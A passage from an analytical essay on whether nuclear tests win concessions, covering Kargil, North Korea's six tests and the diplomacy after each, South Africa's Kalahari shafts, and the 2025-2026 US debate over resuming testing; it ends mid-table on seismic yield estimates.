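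In *Back from nuclear brink*, an extract printed in Khaleej Times, Talbott writes that American officials learned just before that meeting that Pakistan "might be preparing its nuclear forces for deployment". According to Dawn, Bruce Riedel, who advised Clinton on South Asia, later wrote that the army had acted without Sharif's knowledge. Salahuddin calls the claim disputed. If it is true, the preparations alarmed Clinton and made him more determined to get the troops out, and did not help Pakistan hold the heights.

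Pakistan's disguise also made a nuclear threat awkward. To protect the men on the heights, its leaders would have had to threaten to use the bomb if India attacked them, while officially denying that the men were Pakistan's. Even without the disguise, few would have believed that Pakistan would risk its cities for a few mountain posts. Kargil only partly fits Rabinowitz's argument that tests strengthen deterrence. It fits much better with Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking land.

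The weapons may have helped Pakistan more narrowly, by limiting India's response. India did not cross the Line of Control or attack elsewhere along the border, though it had done so in 1965. Fear of a nuclear reply was probably one reason. Another was that restraint was winning India American support, which it would have lost by widening the war. Such deterrence may not have required a test, since Rabinowitz credits Pakistan's untested capability with protecting its nuclear plants from an Indian strike in the 1980s.

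India's tests had failed to prevent the incursion. They also failed to prevent an attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001 by militants based in Pakistan. By Simons's count, India then mobilised 750,000 men against some 250,000 Pakistanis, and the two armies faced each other for ten months without going to war. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days. Both now have good reason to avoid a full-scale war, but smaller-scale fighting has continued.

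### Two larger arsenals

Vajpayee told Talbott early in 1999 that India did not want an arms race and sought only "a credible minimum deterrent". Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but both have expanded their arsenals. In 1998 outsiders estimated that each had material for a few dozen bombs at most. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 India had about 180 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170.

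India has since developed nuclear-armed submarines and missiles that can reach all of China. But its tests did not bring it level with China, the first of the two neighbours Vajpayee described in his letter, which had about 600 warheads by the same estimate. Pakistan has added short-range missiles meant to stop an Indian tank attack. In 1998 its stockpile of fissile material was about one-eighth the size of India's, but today it has nearly as many warheads as India.

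## North Korea's six tests, 2006 to 2017

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. It exploded six devices between October 2006 and September 2017, all in tunnels at its Punggye-ri site. Four months after the first test, it reached an agreement that brought it fuel oil and other benefits. Nine months after the last, Kim Jong Un became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president. These are probably the two most likely cases of a demonstration test quickly winning a concession, if any test has done so.

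### The record

The magnitudes below come from the test ban organisation in Vienna. The yields are only rough ranges, because they are calculated from those magnitudes with the two formulas given earlier for Soviet and American test sites.

| Date | Magnitude | Yield (kilotons) | Pyongyang's stated reason | Security Council resolution | Next diplomatic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3–1.6 | American threats, sanctions and pressure | 1718, 14 October 2006 | American and North Korean envoys meet, 31 October 2006 |
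| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1–4 | To strengthen its deterrent | 1874, 12 June 2009 | Former president Bill Clinton visits Pyongyang, August 2009 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4–12 | American hostility to its satellite launch | 2094, 7 March 2013 | North Korea offers talks, June 2013; Washington declines |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3–10 | Self-defence against the United States | 2270, 2 March 2016 | North Korea cuts off official contact, July 2016 |
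| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7–21 | To prove a warhead for its missiles | 2321, 30 November 2016 | Talks free a detained American student, June 2017 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160–270 | To prove a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile | 2375, 11 September 2017 | Kim offers to send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea, January 2018 |

The test ban organisation estimated the first explosion at about half a kiloton, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *20 лет первым ядерным испытаниям Кима* (2026) in the Russian tabloid Life.ru. Twenty-two of the organisation's seismic stations still recorded it, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a nuclear explosion in North Korea.

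The last test, in 2017, was several hundred times as powerful as the first. The Greek news site Newsbomb gives an estimated yield of about 160 kilotons. American seismologists measured a magnitude of 6.3 instead of 6.1, which would imply at least 290 kilotons. North Korea said the device was a hydrogen bomb, which outsiders still dispute, but a bomb of that yield would devastate a large city whatever its design.

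The explosions also damaged the rock under Mount Mantap, at the test site. Jung (2026) reports in *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* that a team led by Kim Kwang-hee of Pusan National University studied 17 years of seismic data and found that the tests had reactivated dormant faults and set off more than 1,000 earthquakes. The strongest reached only magnitude 3.4, but the team warned that the faults could produce a much larger earthquake.

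None of the tests came with a specific demand and a deadline. North Korea's standing demand is that the United States end its "hostile policy". According to *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz 2018, updated by Ankit Panda in April 2026), North Korean negotiators have usually used this phrase to mean sanctions, criticism of the regime, and American military exercises with South Korea.

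### The first test and the agreement of 2007

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal, called the Agreed Framework, collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and resumed making plutonium. In September 2005, after two years of talks with the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and Russia, it promised to abandon its nuclear programmes in exchange for energy aid and steps towards normal relations.

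Just before the negotiators finished, the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of helping North Korea launder money. Macau's government froze about $25 million in North Korean assets there. North Korea refused to resume the talks until it got the money back. In March 2006 it proposed a direct channel with Washington to settle the matter, but the Bush administration did not let its negotiator, Christopher Hill, meet the North Koreans. In July North Korea launched seven missiles, and China voted with the United States in the Security Council to condemn the launches. On 3 October North Korea announced that it would test a bomb, and it did so six days later.

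On 31 October Hill met his North Korean counterpart and offered a compromise on the frozen accounts. Two agreements followed, in February and October 2007. By the end of 2008 the two sides had exchanged the following:

| North Korea received | North Korea gave |
|---|---|
| About $25 million from Banco Delta Asia | A shutdown of the Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant, with inspectors present |
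| Shipments of heavy fuel oil | Partial disabling of these plants and demolition of the reactor's cooling tower |
| An end to sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act | A written declaration of its plutonium |
| Removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism | An oral promise to allow some inspections |

Both sides conceded less than it appears. The $25 million was North Korea's own money. When President Bush ended the sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act, he immediately reimposed many of them under a different law, and the United States put North Korea back on the terrorism list in 2017. North Korea reportedly declared 38 kilograms of plutonium, but its declaration left out uranium enrichment, its work on weapons and its help with a reactor in Syria. It handed over no plutonium or bombs, and it refused to put its inspection promise into a written agreement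 that the United States would accept. In the spring of 2009 it expelled the inspectors and tested again.

The test probably explains why the two envoys met when they did. Washington had refused for a year to bargain over the frozen accounts, and it dropped that refusal within about three weeks of the explosion. Wertz writes that the test made the crisis more urgent and that the Bush administration then concentrated on stopping North Korea's plutonium production.

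American politics is a weaker explanation for the meeting. Bush's party lost control of Congress on 7 November 2006, and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, resigned the next day, but Hill had met the North Koreans a week before the election. The election may have made it easier for Bush to accept the February agreement.

The financial sanctions affected the deal's terms more than its timing. They had kept North Korea away from the talks for a year, so they are unlikely to explain its return, but they gave the United States something it could easily give back. Most of the other benefits fulfilled promises the parties had made in September 2005, before any test. North Korea therefore used the test mainly to recover a bargain it already had, along with money it had lost since.

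The test showed that neither American sanctions nor Chinese warnings would stop the programme, although an explosion of half a kiloton cannot have made Washington much more afraid of North Korean bombs. This supports Rabinowitz's view that a test can persuade a government that further sanctions will not work.

### Volpe's case that leverage came earlier

North Korea had won a larger package in 1994, twelve years before its first test. The United States delivered $400 million in energy assistance between 1995 and 2002, and an international consortium began building two reactors for North Korea. In return, North Korea froze Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors that, by American estimates, could have made enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year.

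The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy* (2017) that North Korea's bargaining position was strongest in the early 1990s, when it was just becoming able to produce plutonium. At that stage it was threatening to build nuclear weapons and could still stop without losing much. Once it had a large stock of plutonium and had tested a bomb, stopping meant giving up something the regime had come to depend on.

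Volpe's dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), sets out the general theory. A state that bargains with its nuclear programme must convince others that it will build weapons if they refuse its demands and hold back if they agree. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. He calls the point at which a state first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology the "sweet spot".

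In the condition used earlier for a successful threat, a step towards the bomb raises both p1 and p2. In an invented example, the harm D that a North Korean arsenal would do to American interests is 100. Early in the programme, American officials put the chance of an arsenal at 0.6 if they refuse a deal and 0.1 if they accept one, so a deal is worth up to (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50 to them. After a test, they put the chances at 0.95 and 0.8, so a deal is worth at most 15. The test makes the threat more credible but reduces the value of a deal by more than two-thirds.

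The history of North Korea's deals broadly fits this theory, but American distrust may also explain it. By 2007 American officials believed that North Korea had cheated on the 1994 agreement by seeking enrichment technology, so they would have had reason to offer less for its promises even if the programme had not grown. The early stage was also the most dangerous for North Korea, because Yongbyon was vulnerable and the Clinton administration was considering an attack on it. A government that wanted to survive as well as bargain might give up some leverage for the safety of a finished bomb.

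### Sigal's denial of blackmail

Leon Sigal, a longtime American advocate of negotiating with Pyongyang, rejects the word "blackmail". In 38 North's *Bad History*, he argues that North Korea wanted an end to American enmity and was never after money. As the Soviet Union weakened in the late 1980s, Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, sought better relations with the United States, South Korea and Japan to avoid depending on China. Sigal thinks Kim's son and grandson kept the same aim. In his account, North Korea restrained its programme when Washington moved towards ending the enmity and expanded it when Washington did not.

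In 1998 North Korea proposed to stop exporting missiles and developing new ones in exchange for a peace agreement. In October 2002 it offered to give up both uranium enrichment and plutonium production in exchange for diplomatic recognition, a promise of non-aggression and no obstacles to its economic development. The American envoy had orders to read from a script and did not explore the offer. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, later wrote that the offer might have been an opening.

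Sigal's argument concerns what North Korea wanted, and North Korea could have used coercion to get it. He reports that the 1998 offer came with a threat to resume missile tests, which North Korea carried out that August. Demanding normal relations under threat is compellence, even if the government making the demand does not want money.

Sigal is less convincing on 2009. He presents the second nuclear test as a response to Resolution 1874, but the Security Council adopted that resolution 18 days after the test. Before the test, the council had issued only a statement condemning a rocket launch. North Korea's help with the Syrian reactor, which continued during the talks, is also hard to explain as a reaction to American hostility. Sigal concedes that nobody can know whether North Korea would have kept its commitments, since the United States did little to keep its own.

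### Tests that brought no deal

In 2009, President Obama reportedly told his national security team that he wanted to "break the cycle of provocation, extortion, and reward". North Korea conducted four tests between May 2009 and September 2016, but could not plausibly credit any agreement to them.

Bill Clinton visited North Korea in August 2009, ten weeks after the second test, but North Korea obtained the visit by promising to free two American journalists. The only deal of these years was made in February 2012, almost three years after that test. The United States would supply 240,000 tons of food, and North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and work at Yongbyon. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch, which the United States considered a breach. The United States cancelled the food after the launch.

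After its third test, in 2013, North Korea proposed talks without preconditions. The Obama administration thought the offer insincere because North Korea would not first promise to suspend testing. Early in 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States and South Korea cancelled their joint exercises, and Washington ignored the offer. Around the time of the fourth test, the administration relaxed its terms and privately offered to begin peace treaty talks as long as they also covered denuclearisation. According to Wertz, North Korea reportedly dismissed this offer and tested shortly afterwards, so the test cannot have prompted the American offer.

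Some contact or offer of talks followed five of the six tests, three weeks to nine months later. After the fourth, the next notable event was that Washington sanctioned Kim personally over human rights and he cut off official contact. The intervals before talks do not by themselves show that tests bring talks sooner, because some diplomatic contact will eventually follow almost any event. One would have to compare them with intervals in quiet periods, such as the one before the 2012 deal. Six tests are also too few to separate their effect from that of missile launches, prisoners and changes of government.

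### Why Kim turned to diplomacy in 2018

In 2016 and 2017 North Korea carried out three nuclear tests and about 40 ballistic missile launches. It then stopped, and by June 2018 Kim had met the leaders of China, South Korea and the United States. In a University of Maryland working paper, *North Korea's Shift to Diplomacy in 2018*, Aoki (2019) compared four explanations for the change, using official statements, state media and the timing of events.

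She favours the explanation that Kim carried out a plan. On 1 January 2017 he announced that North Korea was in the final stage of preparing to test an intercontinental missile. It tested two in July and its most powerful nuclear device in September, and each time it said it was moving closer to completing its "state nuclear force". Kim declared the force complete only after launching a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, in late November. He made his opening to South Korea about a month later.

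Another possibility is that American military threats frightened Kim into talking. The United States flew B-1B bombers to the Korean peninsula every month from March 2017, and in August Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept threatening the United States. Aoki finds that Pyongyang took the threats seriously but did not stop testing. She thinks the threats may have sped up the testing and led Kim to declare success early. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, believed that North Korea still needed at least two more years and several more tests.

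Trump administration officials gave much of the credit to sanctions. North Korea complained about them more openly than usual and set up a committee to investigate the damage. But it passed up a chance to limit them. After North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile, Russia refused to call it one, which made it harder for the United States to win new sanctions. North Korea publicly attacked Russia for doubting its missile.

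The last explanation is that Kim changed course because of the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, who in June 2017 invited North Korea to the Winter Olympics. Kim ignored him for six months and accepted after declaring his arsenal complete. Aoki concludes that Moon's overtures gave Kim a convenient way to change course, but that Kim could have done so without them.

Her argument from timing is strong, but it rests heavily on statements that North Korea wrote for an audience. A government giving in to sanctions would also have claimed to have finished its work. The harshest sanctions arrived in the second half of 2017, just as the missile programme reached its goal, so timing alone cannot fully separate their effects. Kim's requests a year later suggest that the sanctions hurt him a good deal, even if they did not lead him to negotiate.

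Kim had to demonstrate his missiles as well as the bomb he tested in September 2017. American officials already knew that North Korea could make a bomb that would destroy a city, but they were less sure that it could reach an American city. In April, NBC News had reported that the United States was considering a conventional strike if North Korea prepared a sixth nuclear test. North Korea went ahead with the test, and the United States did not strike. But the later tests cannot fully explain American restraint, because fear of a devastating war in Korea had already influenced American planning in 1994, when North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

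### Singapore and Hanoi

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Kim signed a vague commitment to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and agreed to help recover the remains of American soldiers. He had already halted nuclear and long-range missile tests, released three American prisoners and blown up the tunnels at his test site in front of journalists, though he did not invite technical experts. Trump announced that he would suspend large military exercises with South Korea, but he lifted no sanctions.

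The 2018 suspension of exercises is the concession most likely to have resulted from North Korea's tests. Pyongyang had proposed nearly the same exchange in 2015 and got no answer. By 2018 it had tested three more nuclear devices and a missile that could apparently reach the whole continental United States. But the United States also had a different president. Trump had said in June 2016, before the last two nuclear tests, that he was willing to meet Kim, and he had complained that South Korea did not pay enough for American troops. The suspension may therefore have depended on the change of president rather than on the additional tests.

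The meeting itself gave Kim prestige, which North Korean leaders had long wanted from Washington. The United States gave up little materially by holding it, and Trump seems to have thought it benefited him too.

When the two men met again, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium or enriched uranium. In return he wanted relief from the parts of the 2016 and 2017 UN sanctions that hurt the civilian economy. Trump said Kim had asked him to lift all sanctions. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, replied at a rare press conference that Kim had asked him to lift only some of them.

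Ri was right about the wording, but the sanctions in question did most of the economic damage. If the United States had lifted them, it would have had little left to trade for the bombs, missiles and enrichment plants that it believed North Korea had elsewhere. The United States wanted a comprehensive agreement before it gave relief, and North Korea wanted relief before it offered anything beyond Yongbyon. According to Wertz, Kim's advisers had not prepared him for a refusal, and the two sides did not seriously negotiate an alternative. Talks between officials in Stockholm that October also failed.

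The Hanoi summit fits Volpe's theory fairly well. Closing Yongbyon would have been worth much more to the United States in the 1990s, when it was the whole programme. By 2019 North Korea could close it and keep a working arsenal. Kim stopped nuclear tests in 2018, so Volpe was too pessimistic in one respect when he wrote in 2017 that North Korea was unlikely to freeze its nuclear activities without a major shock. But North Korea apparently went on producing nuclear material and long-range missiles after the Singapore summit.

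As in 2007, much of what North Korea wanted was relief from punishment. If Trump had accepted the offer in Hanoi, Kim would have regained export markets he had lost by testing nuclear weapons and missiles.

### What the sanctions cost

The early sanctions did little economic harm. North Korea's reported trade with China grew from about $2.7 billion in 2009 to $6.9 billion in 2014, a period that included two nuclear tests. Resolution 2270, after the fourth test, was the first to restrict major civilian exports such as coal, but it exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", and coal kept flowing to China for most of 2016. South Korea also closed the Kaesong industrial park, just north of the border, where South Korean companies employed North Korean workers.

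North Korea's serious economic losses began in 2017, when the Security Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited imports of oil, and China began to enforce the rules. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimates that North Korean exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018. The nuclear tests caused only part of this loss, because the council adopted some of the harshest measures in response to missile launches. Trade with China fell by more than 80 percent in 2020, mainly because North Korea closed its border against COVID-19.

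North Korea has found ways around the sanctions. Its tankers have taken on oil from foreign ships at sea, and its hackers steal money. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing a record $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to a headline in the Hindustan Times article *North Korea tests ‘high-density power’ cluster bomb warhead*. If the figure is right, that theft brought in more than twice as much as a year of exports did before the 2017 sanctions.

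Russia has done the most to weaken the sanctions. It voted for them after every nuclear test, but after invading Ukraine in 2022 it needed ammunition. By late 2024 North Korea had sent it thousands of containers of weapons and more than 10,000 soldiers. Russia supplied oil above the UN limit and released frozen North Korean funds. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009. The sanctions remain in force, but no UN body is now responsible for tracing the ships, banks and companies that break them. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The team has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

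Kim has thus obtained more relief by selling shells and sending troops than by testing bombs. Russia's foreign minister has called North Korean denuclearisation a "closed issue". But Russia changed its position because it was fighting a long war, which North Korea could not have planned on in 2017.

### How the neighbours armed

South Korea and the United States answered the tests partly with missile defences. In March 2013, a month after the third test, the Pentagon announced that it would add 14 interceptors to the 30 that protect the United States against long-range missiles. THAAD, an American anti-missile system, became operational in South Korea in May 2017. Moon, who took office that month, at first opposed the system, but after the sixth test he agreed to speed up its deployment. The day after that test, he and Trump agreed to lift the limit on the weight of South Korean missile warheads.

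The allies have since gone further. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger say in planning for nuclear war through a new Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own bomb. In October 2025 Washington backed South Korea's project to acquire its first nuclear-powered submarines. In 2026 South Korea announced plans to launch them in the mid-2030s (Birchall 2026, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*). They will carry conventional weapons.

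In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research body in Seoul, about 76 percent of South Koreans supported their country having nuclear weapons, up from about 56 percent in 2010. A government that decided to build them would start with public support, though that support might shrink if people had to accept sanctions or the loss of the American alliance.

Japan decided in 2022 to acquire missiles that can strike bases in enemy territory and to raise its defence spending towards 2 percent of GDP. North Korea was one reason, although China was the larger one. Japan, South Korea and the United States also began to coordinate more closely, and set up a joint secretariat in 2024. Disputes over Japan's colonial rule in Korea had long made it hard for Japan and South Korea to cooperate. North Korea's weapons did much to bring the three countries together, although it has often tried to divide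 its opponents.

### Nine years without a seventh test

As far as outsiders can tell, North Korea has not conducted a seventh nuclear test. In October 2026, on the twentieth anniversary of the first test, Life.ru wrote that the international monitoring system had confirmed no explosion since 2017. Starr (2026), in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017*, also treats the sixth test as the last and attributes nearly 1,400 earthquakes since then to North Korea's testing. A very small explosion could have escaped detection, but it would have been useless as a demonstration.

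The arsenal has grown anyway. North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads in early 2026 and enough material for perhaps 90, according to the estimate in Wertz. It resumed long-range missile tests in 2022 and passed a law that year declaring its nuclear status "irreversible". In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, said North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

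Trump, now in his second term, said that month that he was eager to meet Kim again during a visit to China. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported that North Korea had not replied and that the two governments had not scheduled a meeting. Kim has said that he could return to talks if the United States drops its hostile policy and respects North Korea's position as a nuclear state.

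## Threatening a test without carrying it out

A government can prepare or announce a nuclear test and then not carry it out. Other governments may offer it something in return for not testing, but they have no reason to do so once the bomb has exploded. South Africa kept two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert for about sixteen years and never exploded a nuclear device in them. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests, and a year later the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion.

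### The shafts in the Kalahari

South Africa's government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, at first for peaceful uses such as mining. Its engineers chose a test site at Vastrap, a military range near Upington, and by 1977 they had drilled two shafts, 385 and 216 metres deep. The deeper shaft could have contained an explosion of about 57 kilotons and the shallower one about 10, by the cube-root rule given earlier for hard rock. The bombs South Africa later built had expected yields of roughly 10 to 18 kilotons.

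According to later South African accounts, the engineers were planning only a rehearsal in August 1977. They meant to lower a device without its enriched uranium into a shaft, because the country had not yet made enough for a bomb. A Soviet satellite photographed the site, and on 6 August the Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the finding with its own satellites. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed South Africa to stop. French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station, and the French foreign minister warned publicly that a test would have grave consequences for relations.

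On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. In October the South African prime minister, John Vorster, told an American television interviewer that he knew of no such promise, but his engineers had already left the site.

South Africa gained nothing by stopping its test preparations, which it had tried to keep secret and had not tied to any demand. But its leaders had seen the Soviet Union and the United States cooperate within three weeks over two test shafts in the desert. They had warned the West about communism in southern Africa for years with much less effect.

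### A strategy for getting Western help

By 1978 South Africa was badly isolated. Cuban troops had been in neighbouring Angola since 1975, and in November 1977 the UN Security Council had made an arms embargo compulsory. Officials working for P.W. Botha, the defence minister and soon prime minister, drew up a nuclear strategy in three steps:

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it could build a bomb.
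2. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South Africa or Namibia, which it then ruled, it would privately tell the United States and perhaps other Western governments that it had one.
3. If they still did not help, it would announce its weapons publicly or explode one underground.

President F.W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993, after dismantling it. He said that South Africa had built six of a planned seven bombs, had never meant to use them, and had hoped that a confidential disclosure would persuade a major power to intervene. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this kind of strategy "catalytic", because the weapons are meant to prompt another country to act.

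The strategy was meant mainly to coerce friendly or half-friendly governments. The threatened harm was a political crisis in which an isolated, newly declared nuclear power would face Soviet-backed troops. Washington might have sent help to avoid that. The bombs used a simple design that didn't need testing, so the underground explosion would have served mainly to alarm people.

The strategy's weak point was that alarmed Western governments might turn against South Africa instead of helping it. In 1977 they had threatened to punish it for testing, and none had offered to protect it. A test during a war might have led them to cut their remaining ties. The strategy also required Washington to believe that South Africa would stay quiet after it got help, although Vorster had disowned the 1977 promise within two months. It is unknown whether the plan would have worked, because South Africa never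 officially went beyond ambiguity.

### The reopened shaft and the war in Angola

South Africa came closest to acting on the plan in the late 1980s. Its army was fighting in Angola alongside the UNITA rebels, against a government that had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. The fighting grew heavier in the second half of 1987, and Fidel Castro sent large reinforcements that November. By mid-1988 Cuban units were close to the Namibian border, much as the strategists had feared ten years earlier.

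In 1987 or 1988 (accounts differ), workers from Armscor, the state arms company, returned to Vastrap. They pumped the water out of one shaft, checked that it was still usable and put up a large metal shed over it. The shed hid the work from satellites, but anyone comparing photographs could see that the site was in use again.

On 22 December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed a settlement in New York. Cuba agreed to withdraw its roughly 50,000 troops from Angola over 27 months, and South Africa agreed to let Namibia become independent. Some South Africans involved in the weapons programme later suggested that foreign intelligence agencies had noticed the shed, and that fear of a test had helped push the Soviet Union and the United States towards the deal.

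This is possible, but the settlement is easy to explain without the shaft. The United States had proposed since 1981 that Cuba withdraw from Angola in exchange for Namibian independence, and Angola and Cuba accepted a full withdrawal in principle in January 1988. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut the cost of Soviet commitments abroad. South Africa was short of foreign credit, was losing white conscripts in a distant war, and no longer controlled the air over southern Angola.

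Castro's account also counts against the claim. He said in 2005 that Cuba had assumed South Africa had nuclear weapons, and that his troops had advanced in groups of no more than 1,000 men so that one bomb could not destroy too many. If so, the Cubans took the weapons seriously enough to change their tactics, but they kept advancing. They also did not need activity at a test site to make them suspect that South Africa had the bomb.

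The shaft may have made the negotiators a little more anxious to finish. But South Africa had to give up Namibia, which it had held since the First World War, and the Americans it hoped to draw in had already been mediating for seven years.

### Washington's bargains over testing

In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014), Rabinowitz argues that the United States made a series of Cold War deals with friendly governments that were developing nuclear weapons. Washington tolerated their programmes, and often supplied other benefits, as long as they did not test. Rabinowitz sees the American understanding with Israel, which historians usually treat as a special case, as the first of three such deals.

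| Government | Understanding | What Washington gave or tolerated | What it expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1969, between President Nixon and Golda Meir | An end to American visits to the Dimona reactor and to pressure to join the NPT | No test and no announcement |
| South Africa | The promise to Carter in 1977, then quieter contacts under President Reagan | Closer relations and looser limits on some nuclear-related exports | No test |
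| Pakistan | 1981, between Reagan and General Zia-ul-Haq | A $3.2 billion aid package and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters | No test |

If she is right, Washington objected more to an open test than to an unacknowledged bomb. A test would have embarrassed an administration that was supporting the country that tested, and Congress would have demanded punishment. Other countries might also have wanted to follow its example. If the bomb was never tested, American officials could claim, however implausibly, not to know about it and continue the relationship.

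A government that holds back from testing can collect such benefits for years. Once it tests, it can only promise not to test again, which is worth less. Volpe similarly argues that North Korea's programme was most useful in bargaining while the country could still stop. This loss of leverage helps explain why American offers to Pakistan grew so quickly after India's tests in May 1998.

It is harder to show that restraint caused the benefits. Reagan wanted to arm Pakistan because Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. He favoured closer ties with South Africa because he regarded it as an ally against communism. Israel had strong support in Washington for reasons that had little to do with tests. The promise not to test removed an obstacle to help that the United States already wanted to give. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Washington let the Pressler sanctions take effect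 even though Pakistan still had not tested.

All three governments also had something to lose in their relations with Washington. A rival that receives no American aid and expects no favours has less to lose, and Russia and China were the rivals Trump named when he ordered American tests.

### Trump's order of October 2025

American officials had considered a test as a bargaining tool before. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* lists a May 2020 *Washington Post* report that members of the first Trump administration had discussed conducting one. A senior official told the newspaper that showing Moscow and Beijing that the United States could test quickly might help Washington negotiate a three-way arms control agreement. The administration left office without testing.

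In October 2025 Russia announced trials of two new nuclear-powered weapons designed to carry nuclear warheads. The Burevestnik is a cruise missile that Russian commanders said had flown about 14,000 kilometres, and the Poseidon is an underwater drone. Neither trial involved a nuclear explosion. President Putin announced the Poseidon trial on 29 October, and Trump gave his order the next day, minutes before he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, TRT World reported. It was still 29 October in Washington.

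Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", and that this would begin immediately. If he was answering the Russian trials, an equal test would have been a missile launch, which the United States already does regularly. If he meant nuclear explosions, he had instructed the wrong department, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*.

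Other members of the government did not settle the question. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on 31 October that resuming testing was "very responsible" and made nuclear conflict less likely (Losey, 2025, *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*). Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon.

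On 17 February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, said at a think tank in Washington that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis. He ruled out giant explosions in the atmosphere and said the standard would be what China and Russia were doing. Tandon reported that he meant low-yield tests like those Washington accuses both countries of conducting in secret. Yeaw gave no date and said the decision was Trump's.

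The threat is difficult to obey because Trump did not say what Russia or China would have to do for the order to lapse. Yeaw's speech implied that they should stop their secret tests, but both deny having conducted any, so neither could openly agree to stop. Washington would also have trouble confirming that explosions too small for most sensors to detect had stopped. American officials could not convincingly lower p2, the chance of harm after compliance in the condition for a successful threat, because they might keep suspecting the other side whatever it did.

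### How long an American test would take

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, has published estimates of how long it would need to prepare an underground test in Nevada. A simple explosion, with few instruments and waivers of some normal rules, would take six to ten months to prepare. A test that would give its scientists detailed data would take 24 to 36 months.

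If Trump's order had started the preparations at once, a simple test could have taken place by the autumn of 2026. Either he had not ordered an explosion or the work was going slowly. In October 2026, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* still reported that Washington had not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests.

A test prepared within the estimated six to ten months could make a political point, but it would tell American scientists little they do not already know. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, and there is little doubt that its weapons work. Another explosion would mainly show that it was willing to break its own 1992 moratorium.

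Digging and wiring a shaft would be a more convincing signal than a social media post, because the work costs money and foreign satellites can watch it. South Africa went further than Trump by drilling its test holes. Trump gave up little by issuing the order, and his own energy secretary played it down within four days.

### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and of preparing larger tests. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the charge in Geneva the day after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. China called it "outright lies". China also accused Washington of trying "to fabricate excuses for resuming" its own tests, according to Singh (2026) in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

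Yeaw gave the evidence eleven days later. He said instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, which he thought was almost certainly a single explosion. He dismissed the possibility of an earthquake or a mining accident. He said the weak signal was probably due to China setting off the device in a large underground cavity.

A normal underground test crushes the rock around the bomb and sends much of the energy outward as seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on the rock is much lower and the walls mostly spring back. In 1966 American scientists exploded a nuclear device with a yield equivalent to 380 tons of TNT in a Mississippi salt cavity left by an earlier test. At low frequencies, the seismic signal looked like that of an explosion about one-seventieth as large.

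The two magnitude formulas given earlier allow a rough check of the American claim:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 2.75, device packed in rock | Yield if a cavity makes the explosion look 70 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
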